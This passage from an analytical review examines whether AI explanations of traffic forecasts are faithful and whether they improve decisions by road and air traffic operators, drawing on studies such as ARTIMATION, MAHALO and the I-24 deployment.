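FedLLM, by Kaur, Sehra and Ebrahimi (2026), is closer to what control rooms need. It forecasts traffic 15 to 60 minutes ahead on freeways in Orange County, California, and lets several road authorities train a shared model without exchanging their traffic data. The text for each forecast includes recent flows from up to three neighbouring detectors. A version trained on pooled data had an average error of 24.38 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 29.01 for the best conventional model. That lead should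 be treated with some caution because the researchers adjusted some of the true values, for instance where a flat outcome didn't fit the recent trend.

FedLLM learned to write explanations by imitating training examples that a program had filled in from the data using fixed rules. In a published example from 4:15 on a Wednesday morning, the model forecasts that flow will rise from 47 to 137 vehicles within an hour. The explanation describes three neighbouring detectors as behaving similarly, although one of them had just recorded 0, 23, 111 and 0 vehicles, which looks more like a fault than steady early-morning traffic.

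### Testing the written reasons

One reason to doubt these explanations is the order of the output. A language model generates text in sequence, so each new word can depend only on what came before. xTP-LLM and FedLLM both give the forecast first, so the written reasons can't have influenced it. The same inputs may have shaped both the forecast and the reasons, but the text doesn't record the calculation. If the reasons came first, they could affect the forecast, but they might not.

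A direct way to test an explanation is to change one factor and run the model again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the changed factor when the decision changes and leaves it out when the decision stays the same. By this standard, the explanation of a traffic forecast should mention rain if, and only if, changing the rain input changes the forecast.

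Both failures occur in other fields. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested language models on medical questions. In one set of results, a Claude model's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had little effect on its answers. GPT-4o's explanations seldom mentioned the patient's mental state, which had one of the largest effects on its answers. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical trial forecasts, deleting the passages one language model had cited left its forecast unchanged in 37% of cases.

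Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLitmus*, ran a related test on traffic. They gave ten general language models a report of a road incident and the readings from nearby detectors, and asked which of three levels of traffic response to expect. They then changed the earlier traffic readings enough to change the correct answer, kept the incident the same, and asked again separately. Their measure of support is:

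support = pairs with the factor cited and both answers correct / pairs with the factor cited

Eight of the ten models cited the traffic readings in over 90% of pairs, but support was never above 22%. Random guessing would get both answers right in about 11% of pairs, and five models did no better than that.

The measure counts a model as unsupported if it gets one answer wrong, even if its forecasts respond to the readings. These models answered only 35% to 42% of ordinary traffic questions correctly, so low support can come from false reasons or poor forecasting. One of the study's financial examples shows a false reason regardless of whether the forecast was right. When an analyst's downgrade was changed to an upgrade, the model's explanation changed from bad news to good news, but it forecast a sharp fall both times.

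A control centre could run a simpler version of this test before adopting such a tool. Staff would collect past forecasts that cite rain, change the weather in the input text to dry and run the model again. They would also need to rerun the model on the original text, because the output of many language models is partly random. If forecasts move by 4 km/h on average when the rain is removed and by 3 km/h when nothing changes, rain had little effect on them. As with deletion tests for attributions, the altered case has to be realistic, so staff would also need to improve the visibility in the input.

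Another option is to use the language model only to word the explanation. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) takes a forecast from elsewhere and requires every claim in the explanation to have evidence in the data or in a retrieved source. That would catch a false statement about the weather, but not a true statement about weather that didn't affect the forecast. If an additive model makes the forecast, software can catch both by comparing each reason with the model's terms. For example, the traffic manager would see a sentence saying that rain lowered the forecast speed by 20 km/h only if the model had subtracted 20 km/h for rain.

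## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation can accurately reflect how a model made its prediction and still fail to change a traffic manager's decision, or even make it worse. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. Most trials with working staff have been in air traffic control, and they have mainly measured participants' opinions of the explanations.

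### What trials measure

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Many used questionnaires on how clear, trustworthy or satisfying the explanations seemed. Others gave people tasks and recorded their accuracy, time and errors.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Why a good result isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings and stated preferences | People can like a display that misleads them |
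| Stated trust | Ratings of confidence in the tool | The tool may not deserve that much trust |
| Understanding | Self-ratings, or questions about the model | People can overrate their own understanding |
| Workload | Ratings, brain activity, heart rate | Less effort may mean less checking |
| Speed | Time from advice to response | A fast decision can be wrong |
| Correct decisions | Share of decisions that were right | Following a good model blindly also scores well |
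| Correct rejection of bad advice | Share of wrong advice rejected | The same person may also reject good advice |

An experiment in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers, compared a display that let operators choose which information to see with one that didn't. The choice made operators faster (p = 0.04) and raised their trust from 3.66 to 4.04 (p = 0.01). Their performance score rose from 50.6% to 55.0%, which the paper describes as an improvement, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect.

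### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Suppose a traffic manager decides whether to switch on a queue warning, and the model's advice is right 80 times out of 100. Since the choice is yes or no, rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice leads to the wrong one. The share of correct decisions is then:

correct decisions = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

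Here a is the share of advice that is right, c is the share of right advice the manager follows, and w is the share of wrong advice the manager follows. The figures in the table are invented.

| Display | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 64 | 8 | 72 | 76 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 68 | 16 | 84 | 72 |
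| With a useful explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation increases acceptance the most and leads to the fewest correct decisions. Researchers who measured only trust or acceptance would therefore choose the worst of the three displays. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) draws on research that distinguishes trust (an attitude) from reliance (a behaviour). Higher trust is an improvement only if people had been rejecting too much good advice.

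Misleading explanations can make people trust a model that is wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on 41 people, according to *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All participants saw the same wrong decisions, but some saw explanations that named features the model hadn't used. They were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who saw no explanation. The researchers distorted the explanations on purpose, so the effect of ordinary explanations may not be the same size. But an attribution method with low fidelity could also name the wrong features, and a traffic manager would have no way of noticing.

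Other experiments found benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that explanations help people perform better when working with AI. It also cites a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival in which people made better decisions with explanations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work reporting that explanations can reduce over-reliance.

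These results are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on whether people can check it. If the explanation names a junction, a traffic manager can look at that junction on a camera and catch a wrong forecast, but an explanation that cites only "recent network conditions" can only make the forecast sound better supported.

A trial also has to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it explains. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) did this by comparing people who decided alone, people who saw a model's prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. Comparing only the first and third groups would not show whether a benefit came from the prediction or the explanation.

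### ARTIMATION, three displays for air traffic controllers

ARTIMATION, a project in the European air traffic management research programme SESAR, tested explanations on the task of keeping aircraft apart (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). A genetic algorithm searched for course changes that would prevent aircraft from passing too close to each other.

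The study had 21 participants, 10 experts and 11 students according to its abstract, but 11 experts and 10 students according to its methods section. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former air traffic controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to start work in control centres.

Everyone used three displays:

- The black box showed only the proposed solution, with numbered instructions for each aircraft.
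- The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would choose and answered questions. They did this three times with each display, the first time as a warm-up. The order of the displays varied between participants. The table gives some of the average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

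| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| I felt confident using it | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| It would make me more accurate | 3.44 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

The display with no explanation did best on most questions. Participants found it significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001), and reported understanding its solutions better than the storyboard's (p = 0.030). Trust didn't differ significantly between displays. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the display with no explanation, mainly because they found it simple and could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students also chose it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard.

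Familiarity may explain part of this result, since the black box looked most like the tools the experts already used. The experts also tended to compare the algorithm's solution with their own and assume theirs was better. Students were more willing to treat the two solutions as equal, and more of them said a different proposal made them doubt their own. Such doubt could help students correct their mistakes, but it could be dangerous if it led them to accept a wrong solution from the algorithm.

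Participants worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen and that studying the storyboard would distract them from other aircraft. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when decisions are urgent and using them for training, testing a system and reviewing unexpected behaviour afterwards.

The study supports only the narrower conclusion that experienced staff disliked these two explanations for this task. The paper reports how much participants thought the tools would improve their work, but not whether the solutions they drew were safe or efficient. It also doesn't mention giving participants deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped them catch an error.

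### The heat map and brain activity

A later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), reaches a more favourable conclusion about the heat map. The study compared the heat map with the black box, using scalp electrodes to estimate workload. It took place at the same school as ARTIMATION, and its participants match ARTIMATION's in number, age, sex and occupation. They are almost certainly the same 21 people, which would make this a second analysis rather than a replication.

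The workload index is a ratio of two kinds of brain activity:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta activity at the front of the head usually rises with mental effort, while alpha activity towards the back usually falls. The index was lower with the heat map for both experts and students (p = 0.034), but the choice of display accounted for only about 1.6% of its total variation. A lower index is also hard to interpret without knowing what people did, because they may have understood the situation more easily or examined it less closely.

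Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048), based on two combined questions about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found that the black box scored significantly higher. Cartocci and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so their result is weak evidence that explanations make controllers more willing to adopt a tool.

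Participants thought both displays would affect their work about equally (p = 0.620). Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors in resolving conflicts, so they couldn't confirm any benefit to performance.

### Transparent and personalised advice

A larger SESAR experiment, part of the MAHALO project, varied both the advice and the amount of information that came with it. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports data from 32 of the 34 air traffic controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice, based on their own earlier solutions, the group's solutions, or an algorithm that ignored their preferences.

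The advice came with three levels of information. The lowest was a line showing the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe speeds and headings, and the highest added a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, for 18 runs each.

The kind of advice affected how much controllers agreed with it in three of the four combinations of country and scenario. Personal advice didn't always get the most agreement. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, and more with personal and group advice in one Swedish scenario. Westin and colleagues suggest that the personal models were unstable, because each relied on only six of a controller's solutions and most controllers didn't always solve the same conflict the same way.

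The amount of information had no significant overall effect on any outcome, though responses tended to be worse with more of it. The likely reason is that the diagram and text showed how far apart the advice was meant to keep the aircraft. The legal minimum is 5 nautical miles at the same height, but the optimised advice in Sweden was designed to keep them more than 10 apart. A controller who was content with 7 could see the difference and change the heading. Controllers whose own preference was close to the advice generally responded as well or better with more information, while the others tended to respond worse.

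Lower acceptance isn't necessarily a failure. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes lead them to reject it. But their experiment measured agreement, acceptance and speed, and a controller who changed safe advice to suit a personal preference had not caught a mistake. These measures don't show whether the extra information would have helped controllers reject unsafe advice.

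### When air traffic controllers want an explanation

Researchers in the earlier trials assumed that controllers needed explanations. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries about 11 purposes an explanation might serve in a hypothetical system that proposes solutions to conflicts.

All eight participants wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying decisions to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the system, or for finding out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. When they agreed with the advice, seven of the eight needed no explanation, and the other wanted one only on request. When they disagreed, half wanted an explanation, and the rest either didn't or were undecided.

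The controllers also ranked the purposes by importance. Ensuring safety had a median rank of 1.5, while reports and communication, the purposes for which they most wanted explanations, came last at 9.25 and 9.5. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant in this small group (p = 0.098), and people may use a real system differently from how they say they would use an imagined one. Still, the interviews suggest that a "why?" button would suit controllers better than an explanation that appears every time.

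*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from Project Bluebird, a British research programme in which controllers watched two automated agents manage simulated traffic. Both agents highlighted the other aircraft that affected each decision. This helped controllers see that one agent had wrongly treated a faster aircraft as a risk when it was catching up at only 12 knots. A traffic manager could similarly use a highlighted junction to see whether a forecast depends on an irrelevant queue.

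The second agent also displayed its complete plans, which controllers found useful but hard to take in. Repeated mistakes lowered their trust even when they could see what an agent was doing. The controllers were able to criticise an agent's reasoning, but they only observed and commented, so the sessions did not test whether seeing that reasoning would have improved their decisions.

Another SESAR project, TAPAS, tested explanations on staff who manage air traffic flow. These staff balance the number of flights against airspace capacity, which is closer to a road traffic manager's work than keeping individual aircraft apart. SESAR JU, the partnership that runs the programme, said feedback from the simulations confirmed that explainability is a key to trust and acceptance. Its statement comes from the project's funder and doesn't include the number of participants or any measure of their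 decisions.

### Rail dispatchers and road traffic managers

Rail dispatchers decide which of two delayed trains should use a section of track first. In Italy, a rule-based system proposes an answer, but most dispatchers ignore it. Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues, in *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks*, attribute this to the system not explaining its proposals. They also note that the same trains often conflict at the same time every day and that experienced dispatchers already know what to do, which may also explain why they ignore the system.

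One display designed for dispatchers shows a decision tree, the three most important inputs to a second model, the expected costs of each choice and the results of past decisions. Its designers demonstrated it by describing how a dispatcher might use it in an imagined conflict. They report no trial with dispatchers.

In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 studies of AI-based tools for control rooms, seven of which dealt with explainability. Two of the 25 concerned railways and none concerned road traffic. In one of the railway studies, by Sobrie and Verschelde, the tool explained its advice with SHAP and showed staff how their decisions compared with those of colleagues. According to Mancuso and colleagues, interviews explored whether the explanations were relevant and how they affected trust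 and understanding. Interviews of this kind don't measure whether dispatchers chose the right train more often.

Some rail companies already use explanations outside the control room. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that data scientists and business experts use them to find faults in models, and that investigators use them to look for the causes of incidents. These uses resemble the reports and reviews that air traffic controllers wanted explanations for.

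No published trial appears to have compared the quality of road traffic managers' decisions with and without an explanation. The STEP pilot in Utrecht tested a forecasting tool without a comparison group. Claims that explanations improve road traffic management therefore rest on evidence from other fields or on researchers' judgement of what looks helpful.

### Simple and detailed displays

Peixoto and colleagues studied how to present explanations of traffic forecasts to users with sight loss. Their prototype forecast traffic flow and explained the forecast with LIME or SHAP, each in a simple and a detailed version. Ten people with sight loss signed up for an online session. Four attended, and one left because of technical problems.

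The remaining three participants agreed that the detailed versions contained more information but the simple ones gave a better overall understanding. They preferred short paragraphs or lists to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when a screen reader read out the row headings. The participants were asked to imagine the needs of a blind traffic manager and made no traffic decisions. Their comments are useful for designing an accessible display but are not evidence of how it would affect decisions.

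Peixoto and colleagues conclude from their review that expert users tend to want more detailed explanations, while non-experts may prefer simple ones. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, recommend matching the detail to the reader's expertise. Traffic managers are experts in traffic but not in models, so they may want detail about the road and very little about how the model calculates its predictions.

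A short explanation also has to be relevant to the operator's work. In a second ARTIMATION test, described by Fennedy and colleagues, air traffic controllers saw the main factors behind forecasts of take-off delays. They preferred one of the three explanation methods but criticised all three because the factors had little relevance to their work.

### From aviation to roads

Cartocci and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply even to controllers in airport towers, who have less time than those managing aircraft en route. Roads differ further because traffic managers have less control over drivers, who can ignore a diversion sign, than air traffic controllers have over pilots. Several solutions to an air traffic conflict may be equally safe, so a controller can reject good advice as a matter of preference. A road speed forecast, however, can be compared with later detector measurements,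 so it is easier to tell whether a traffic manager was right to doubt it.

The problem of explanations taking up attention is more likely to carry over to traffic managers, because they also watch several screens and may have only minutes to respond to an incident. Experienced managers will probably compare a forecast with their own expectation, as the air traffic controllers did, and have little use for an explanation when the two agree. Students in ARTIMATION rated every display as more acceptable than the experts did, so a road authority that tested a tool only on trainees could overestimate how readily experienced managers would accept it.

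A control centre could use recorded traffic to test whether explanations improve managers' decisions. Managers would see past forecasts, some with an explanation and some without, and decide whether to switch on a queue warning. The centre would then compare their choices with the speeds that followed, leaving out cases where staff had intervened. Some of the forecasts would have to be wrong so that the centre could measure over-reliance.

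The number of wrong forecasts largely determines how big the trial must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, each display needs about n of them:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of wrong forecasts that managers reject without the explanation, and p₂ is the share they reject with it. In the earlier invented example, the useful explanation raised this share from 60% to 80%, which gives n = 79. If one forecast in five is wrong, the trial needs about 395 forecasts per display, or roughly 20 for each of 20 managers. A real trial would need more, because the formula assumes independent decisions and one person's decisions tend to be alike.

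Even a trial of that size would miss effects that take months to develop. ARTIMATION's participants feared that controllers who came to trust such a tool would stop checking its suggestions and gradually lose their skills. To watch for this, a centre that adopts explanations could replay a few incorrect forecasts every few months and record how many its staff still reject.

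## Which operational decisions explanations can help

A traffic manager may have seconds to decide whether to act on a forecast, but weeks to decide whether to replace the forecasting model. The table lists six decisions in order of the time usually available, based on rough estimates.

| Decision | Time | What the manager needs to know | Most useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or override a forecast | Seconds | Which place or reading to check | One-line attribution |
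| Choose a sign message or diversion | A few minutes | How far the queue will reach and what is causing it | Forecasts with and without the incident |
| Send a crew | A few minutes, then updates | How long the road will stay blocked | A range of durations and the incident facts behind it |
| Find a faulty detector or failing model | Minutes to days | Which input or component is causing the error | Attribution by detector, then sensitivity tests |
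| Review an incident | Days | What the model received and how it responded | Full attribution and repeat runs with changed inputs |
| Keep a model in service | Weeks | When the model fails and why | Global explanations and errors by condition |

Some explanation methods are too slow for the quickest decisions. Kitahara and colleagues report that their Tokyo queue model takes 0.02 seconds on one graphics processor to forecast up to an hour ahead. The next table applies that speed to a network of 498 detectors, the size of the English one described earlier. It assumes the software runs one case at a time, and that a forward and a backward pass together take three times as long as a forecast.

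| Method | Model runs | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Change one input | 2 | 0.04 seconds |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 50 forward and backward passes | 3 seconds |
| Reset each detector in turn | 499 | 10 seconds |
| Shapley values by detector, 100 random orders | 49,900 | 17 minutes |

Software that runs many cases at once would be faster, but it can't shorten reading time. A manager can take in one sentence in a few seconds, while a chart of 20 factors would probably take most of a minute.

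### Accepting or overriding a forecast

A manager who doubts a forecast needs to know where to look. An explanation such as "40 km/h slower than five minutes ago, mostly because of slow traffic at Junction 12" is quick to compute and read, and it shows the manager which camera to check. The main danger is over-reliance.

The prototype by Peixoto and colleagues first shows users the forecast and the detector's readings. Users who want an explanation must then choose between LIME and SHAP. A traffic manager has no basis for that choice, so the centre should make it in advance.

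Some systems act too often for anyone to review each decision. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, 67 overhead signs can change speed limits every 30 seconds, or 134 decisions a minute. The learned controller that Zhang and colleagues installed there uses five numbers for each sign: speed and occupancy from two radar detectors, and the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. Fixed rules then correct the result. For example, the limit can drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, and it must stay close to the measured traffic speed. The control centre required the second rule, which makes the limits easy to explain to drivers.

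Limits that follow traffic speed are also easy for staff to interpret. Tennessee's transportation department published interviews with four staff members in its final report on the project (TDOT, 2025). A morning-shift operator described spotting crashes by looking for low limits at an unusual time and place, often before the police had received a call. An evening operator had set the screen to show only the signs with reduced limits. Both were describing an earlier, rules-based version of the system, but this is still a documented case of staff using a system's output without any attribution to find a problem.

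TDOT also wanted the system to get operators to follow its recommendations. Two of its goals were for staff to modify few suggestions and ignore few, but staff who relied too much on the system would also meet those goals. In the published interviews, only one operator rated the suggestions, giving them five out of five and saying they were usually as expected. TDOT concluded that staff seldom modified or ignored suggestions, but it gives no count.

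### Choosing a sign message or diversion

Before diverting traffic, a manager needs to know how far the queue will reach and whether the other road has room. Kitahara and colleagues' model can forecast the queue with and without an accident in well under a second. In their examples, the accident's effect varied with the traffic conditions, so a fixed rule of thumb would be a poor substitute. Like other what-if forecasts, this comparison doesn't show whether a diversion would work. It also leaves out the local knowledge described in Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, such as which residential streets are poorly suited to diverted traffic.

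Recommendations can also reverse within minutes. TDOT describes an earlier system in New York under which traffic swung back and forth between a main road and its alternatives. If a system recommends a diversion and withdraws it two minutes later, the manager needs to know what changed. An attribution that uses the inputs to the previous recommendation as its reference would show this.

Crash-risk models can help managers decide when to warn approaching drivers. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran in a control centre in central Florida. After a crash on one of three freeways, the model estimates the risk of a secondary crash at the scene and on five road segments upstream. It updates the estimate every minute for two hours, and each update takes 38 seconds on average. Traffic managers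 receive a warning when the risk passes a threshold. Between 1 November and 18 December 2023, the model predicted 19 of 24 secondary crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.34.

That false-alarm rate would produce many false warnings, because secondary crashes are rare. In the model's four years of data, about 23 in every 1,000 crashes led to another. If the rate applies to each crash, the model would warn correctly after 18 of those 23 and falsely after 332 of the other 977, so about one warning in 19 would be right.

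An explanation could help managers decide which warnings to check first. Han and colleagues' SHAP results link secondary crashes to low and widely varying speeds upstream, both of which a manager can see on a screen. But when the model predicts whether a crash is likely to cause another, the most important factor is the length of the next road segment downstream, which never changes and so gives the manager nothing to check. Han and colleagues describe sending managers the warning, but they present the SHAP results as an analysis of the model.

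### Sending crews

A manager deciding whom to send to an incident wants to know how long the road will stay blocked. In *Dynamic and interpretable hazard-based models of traffic incident durations*, Kalair and Connaughton (2021) trained models on 4,415 incidents on London's M25 motorway and tested them on another 2,011. They measured duration from the operator's report until traffic had returned to normal. The models give a probability for each possible duration, and some update these probabilities as new speed and flow readings arrive.

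For incidents lasting at least an hour, one neural network's duration forecasts had an average error of 41% at the start, or about 25 minutes for a one-hour incident. The error fell to 22% halfway through and 10% near the end. The forecast is therefore least accurate when the manager first has to choose a crew. At that point, a range of durations is more useful than a detailed list of reasons.

Kalair and Connaughton used SHAP to find out what influenced the forecasts made half an hour into an incident. Time of day mattered most for the chance that the incident would end three hours later, plausibly because an incident that runs into the rush hour may take longer to clear. For the next five minutes, the strongest influences were patterns that the network had learned from recent traffic readings. The researchers could not say what these patterns represent, so displaying them would not help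 a manager.

Other studies identify inputs that managers can easily understand but would struggle to act on. In *A Bi-level Framework for Traffic Accident Duration Prediction* (2023), the most influential inputs are wind chill, precipitation and wind direction, which don't help a manager decide which crew to send. *Arterial incident duration prediction using a bi-level framework of extreme gradient-tree boosting* (2019) shows how much each input contributes to a forecast of 36.99 minutes, and reports that incidents can be almost 20 minutes shorter when traffic flow is higher. Minor crashes probably both leave more room for traffic and take less time to clear, so this result doesn't show that letting more vehicles past would clear a crash sooner.

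Facts about the incident itself are more useful. Kalair and Connaughton cite an older study in which six factors explained 81% of the variation in duration: lanes affected, vehicles involved, truck involvement, time of day, police response time and weather. A manager can confirm most of these by camera or radio, and a blocked lane or an overturned truck directly affects what equipment to send. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem because an incident report has far fewer inputs than a network of detectors.

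### A forecast that rests on one detector

Suppose a motorway has three detectors 400 metres apart, A, B and C, ordered from upstream to downstream. At 4:00 pm, all three show 100 km/h, and the model forecasts 95 km/h for the next 15 minutes. At 4:05 pm, B shows 12 km/h while A and C still show 100 km/h, and the forecast drops to 40 km/h. Using the 4:00 pm readings as the baseline, attribution assigns 52 km/h of the 55 km/h drop to B.

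There may have been a crash at detector B, with a queue that hasn't reached A yet, or B may be broken. The explanation is the same in both cases, but it narrows the search from hundreds of detectors to one.

The manager turns a camera towards B. If it shows stationary vehicles, the manager accepts the forecast, posts a warning and sends a crew. If traffic is flowing freely, the manager overrides the forecast, marks B as faulty and reports it for repair. Running the model again without B's reading should then bring the forecast back to about 92 km/h. The camera check can also be wrong, for instance if the camera is pointing at the opposite carriageway.

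If no camera covers B, the neighbouring detectors can settle the question a little later. The speed at which the back of a queue moves is the change in flow divided by the change in density:

w = (q₂ − q₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

If each lane carries 1,500 vehicles per hour at 100 km/h, its density is 15 vehicles per kilometre. In a queue moving at 12 km/h with 60 vehicles per kilometre, the flow is 720 vehicles per hour. The back of the queue then moves at (720 − 1,500) / (60 − 15) = −17.3 km/h, or 17.3 km/h upstream, and would reach A in about 83 seconds. The drop in flow would reach C in about 14 seconds, because vehicles there are still travelling at 100 km/h. If the next five-minute readings from A and C are both normal, B is almost certainly broken.

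For this to work, the display has to show individual detectors, not a group such as "traffic near Junction 12", and it should mark estimated readings. The I-24 software fills gaps in its sensor data by interpolation, so an explanation of such a system might include a reading that no detector recorded.

A simple program that compares neighbouring detectors could flag B without any explanation of the model. The attribution also shows that B's reading is responsible for this forecast. If 25 of a network's 498 detectors were faulty, most might have little effect on the current decision, and the explanation would show which ones to deal with first.

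### Finding a failing model

Sometimes the detectors work and the model is at fault, which is the situation Ou and colleagues had in mind. A simple explanation can be enough to find the cause. On I-24, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each fixed rule overrode the learned controller over six months and about 34 million decisions. On the westbound side, the rules overrode it 19% of the time, and the rule that enforces each sign's maximum limit accounted for 16 of those 19 percentage points.

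The cause was an assumption in training that every sign had a maximum of 70 mph, when six signs in each direction had lower maximums. Excluding those signs, the controller's choice was left unchanged about 98% of the time. A log of which rule had overridden the controller was enough to find the mismatch, without SHAP or any other attribution method. The developers made the diagnosis, though, not the control centre's staff. A forecasting model without such rules would need sensitivity tests or attributions instead.

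A system can perform well on average while part of it fails. Even without the six signs, the rules overrode the controller 13.5% of the time in the eastbound peak hours, mostly to bring the speed limit closer to the actual traffic speed.

### Reviewing an incident

After an incident, staff may want to know why the model missed a queue or why a manager rejected a correct warning. They have time for slow methods, such as Shapley values estimated from many random feature orders. They can also rerun the model with a missing detector's data restored, to see whether the forecast would have been right. The centre has to save the inputs, the model version and the display that staff saw, because a later version may give a different explanation.

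Hindsight can distort any review, since almost any factor seems important once people know the outcome. Incomplete records can also mislead reviewers. TDOT compared its records with the crashes detected by 276 high-resolution cameras along a stretch of I-24. Over about five months, the control centre's database contained only 56% of those crashes, and 36% appeared in neither that database nor the one for police-reported crashes. A warning that looks false in a review may therefore have been a correct response to an unrecorded crash.

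Incident durations can be just as uncertain. The average clearance time in the control centre's database was 333 minutes before the new system and 267 minutes afterwards. Yet staff estimated that incidents had taken about 45 minutes to clear outside peak periods and 90 minutes during them, and said that clearance times had not changed much. The database may cover more kinds of incident, or its records may be closed late. Predictions from a model trained on those times would reflect recording practice as well as traffic conditions, and an explanation could describe the model accurately without revealing this.

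### Keeping a model in service

A centre deciding whether to keep using a model needs to know how accurate the model is in different conditions and whether its behaviour has changed. Han and colleagues' model detected 91% of secondary crashes in tests on past data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.20. In live use, it detected 79%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.34. There were only 24 live cases, so the 95% confidence interval for detection runs from about 60% to 91%, and part of the drop in detection may be due to chance. The rise in false alarms would still be a good reason to investigate.

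Global explanations, which show how much each input contributes to the forecasts on average, can help staff find out why a model has become less accurate. Staff could record each input's average share when they accept the model and compare it with the share a few months later. If the share for recent speeds has fallen and the share for time of day has risen, a data feed may have failed. But a stable average doesn't show that the model is still accurate, and it can hide a problem that occurs only during incidents.

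New versions also need testing. On I-24, the developers run each new version on live data for about a month without letting it control the signs. The transportation department then checks it against a list of expected responses. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. These tests check behaviour directly, so an explanation is most useful when a version fails and the developers need to know why.

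### Explanations used in service

The table separates what staff have received in practice from what researchers have shown in papers.

| Application | Setting | Output for users | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-24 decision support | In service | Speed limits and suggested responses | Fixed rules that correct the learned controller |
| Florida secondary crashes | In service | Warnings above a risk threshold | SHAP rankings in the paper |
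| M25 incident durations | Tests on past incidents | Probabilities of each duration | SHAP rankings in the paper |
| Peixoto and colleagues' prototype | Sessions with test users | Flow forecasts | LIME and SHAP on request |

Forecasts can be useful in practice without any explanation. In Intertraffic's *Can AI fix traffic jams?*, Anna Jordan, head of the software supplier Alchera Technologies, says that flow forecasts for the M25 cut a ten-night roadworks project to five nights by showing when traffic would be light enough for crews to work safely. This is the supplier's own account, and Jordan doesn't mention any explanation of the forecasts.

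Language models are further from routine use. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 127 reports. It classes 97 as offline or simulated tests, 26 as demonstrations without such a test, three as concepts and only one as a live pilot. None documented sustained routine use. In the pilot, a model controlled signals at ten junctions under expert supervision. Average queues were 31.3 with the model and 34.5 under manual control, in unstated units. This comparison did not test whether explanations in words would help staff.

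### Real-time decisions or diagnosis

Explanations are easier to justify for diagnosis and review than for real-time decisions. An analyst has time to use slower methods, reset the inputs that an explanation identifies and compare the result with camera footage or later measurements. If the explanation is wrong, the analyst loses some time. During an incident, a wrong explanation could lead to an unnecessary diversion or a missed warning, and the manager would have little chance to test it. Air traffic controllers also wanted explanations mainly for writing reports, justifying decisions and learning. In real time, the strongest case is for a short message that identifies a detector or stretch of road to check.

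One objection is that the first few minutes of an incident matter most, and a review can only help drivers who come later. On I-24, the learned controller responded to unusual congestion in less than a minute on average, while the control centre's report came more than nine minutes after the congestion began. If an explanation helped a manager confirm a crash two minutes sooner, it might prevent a second crash.

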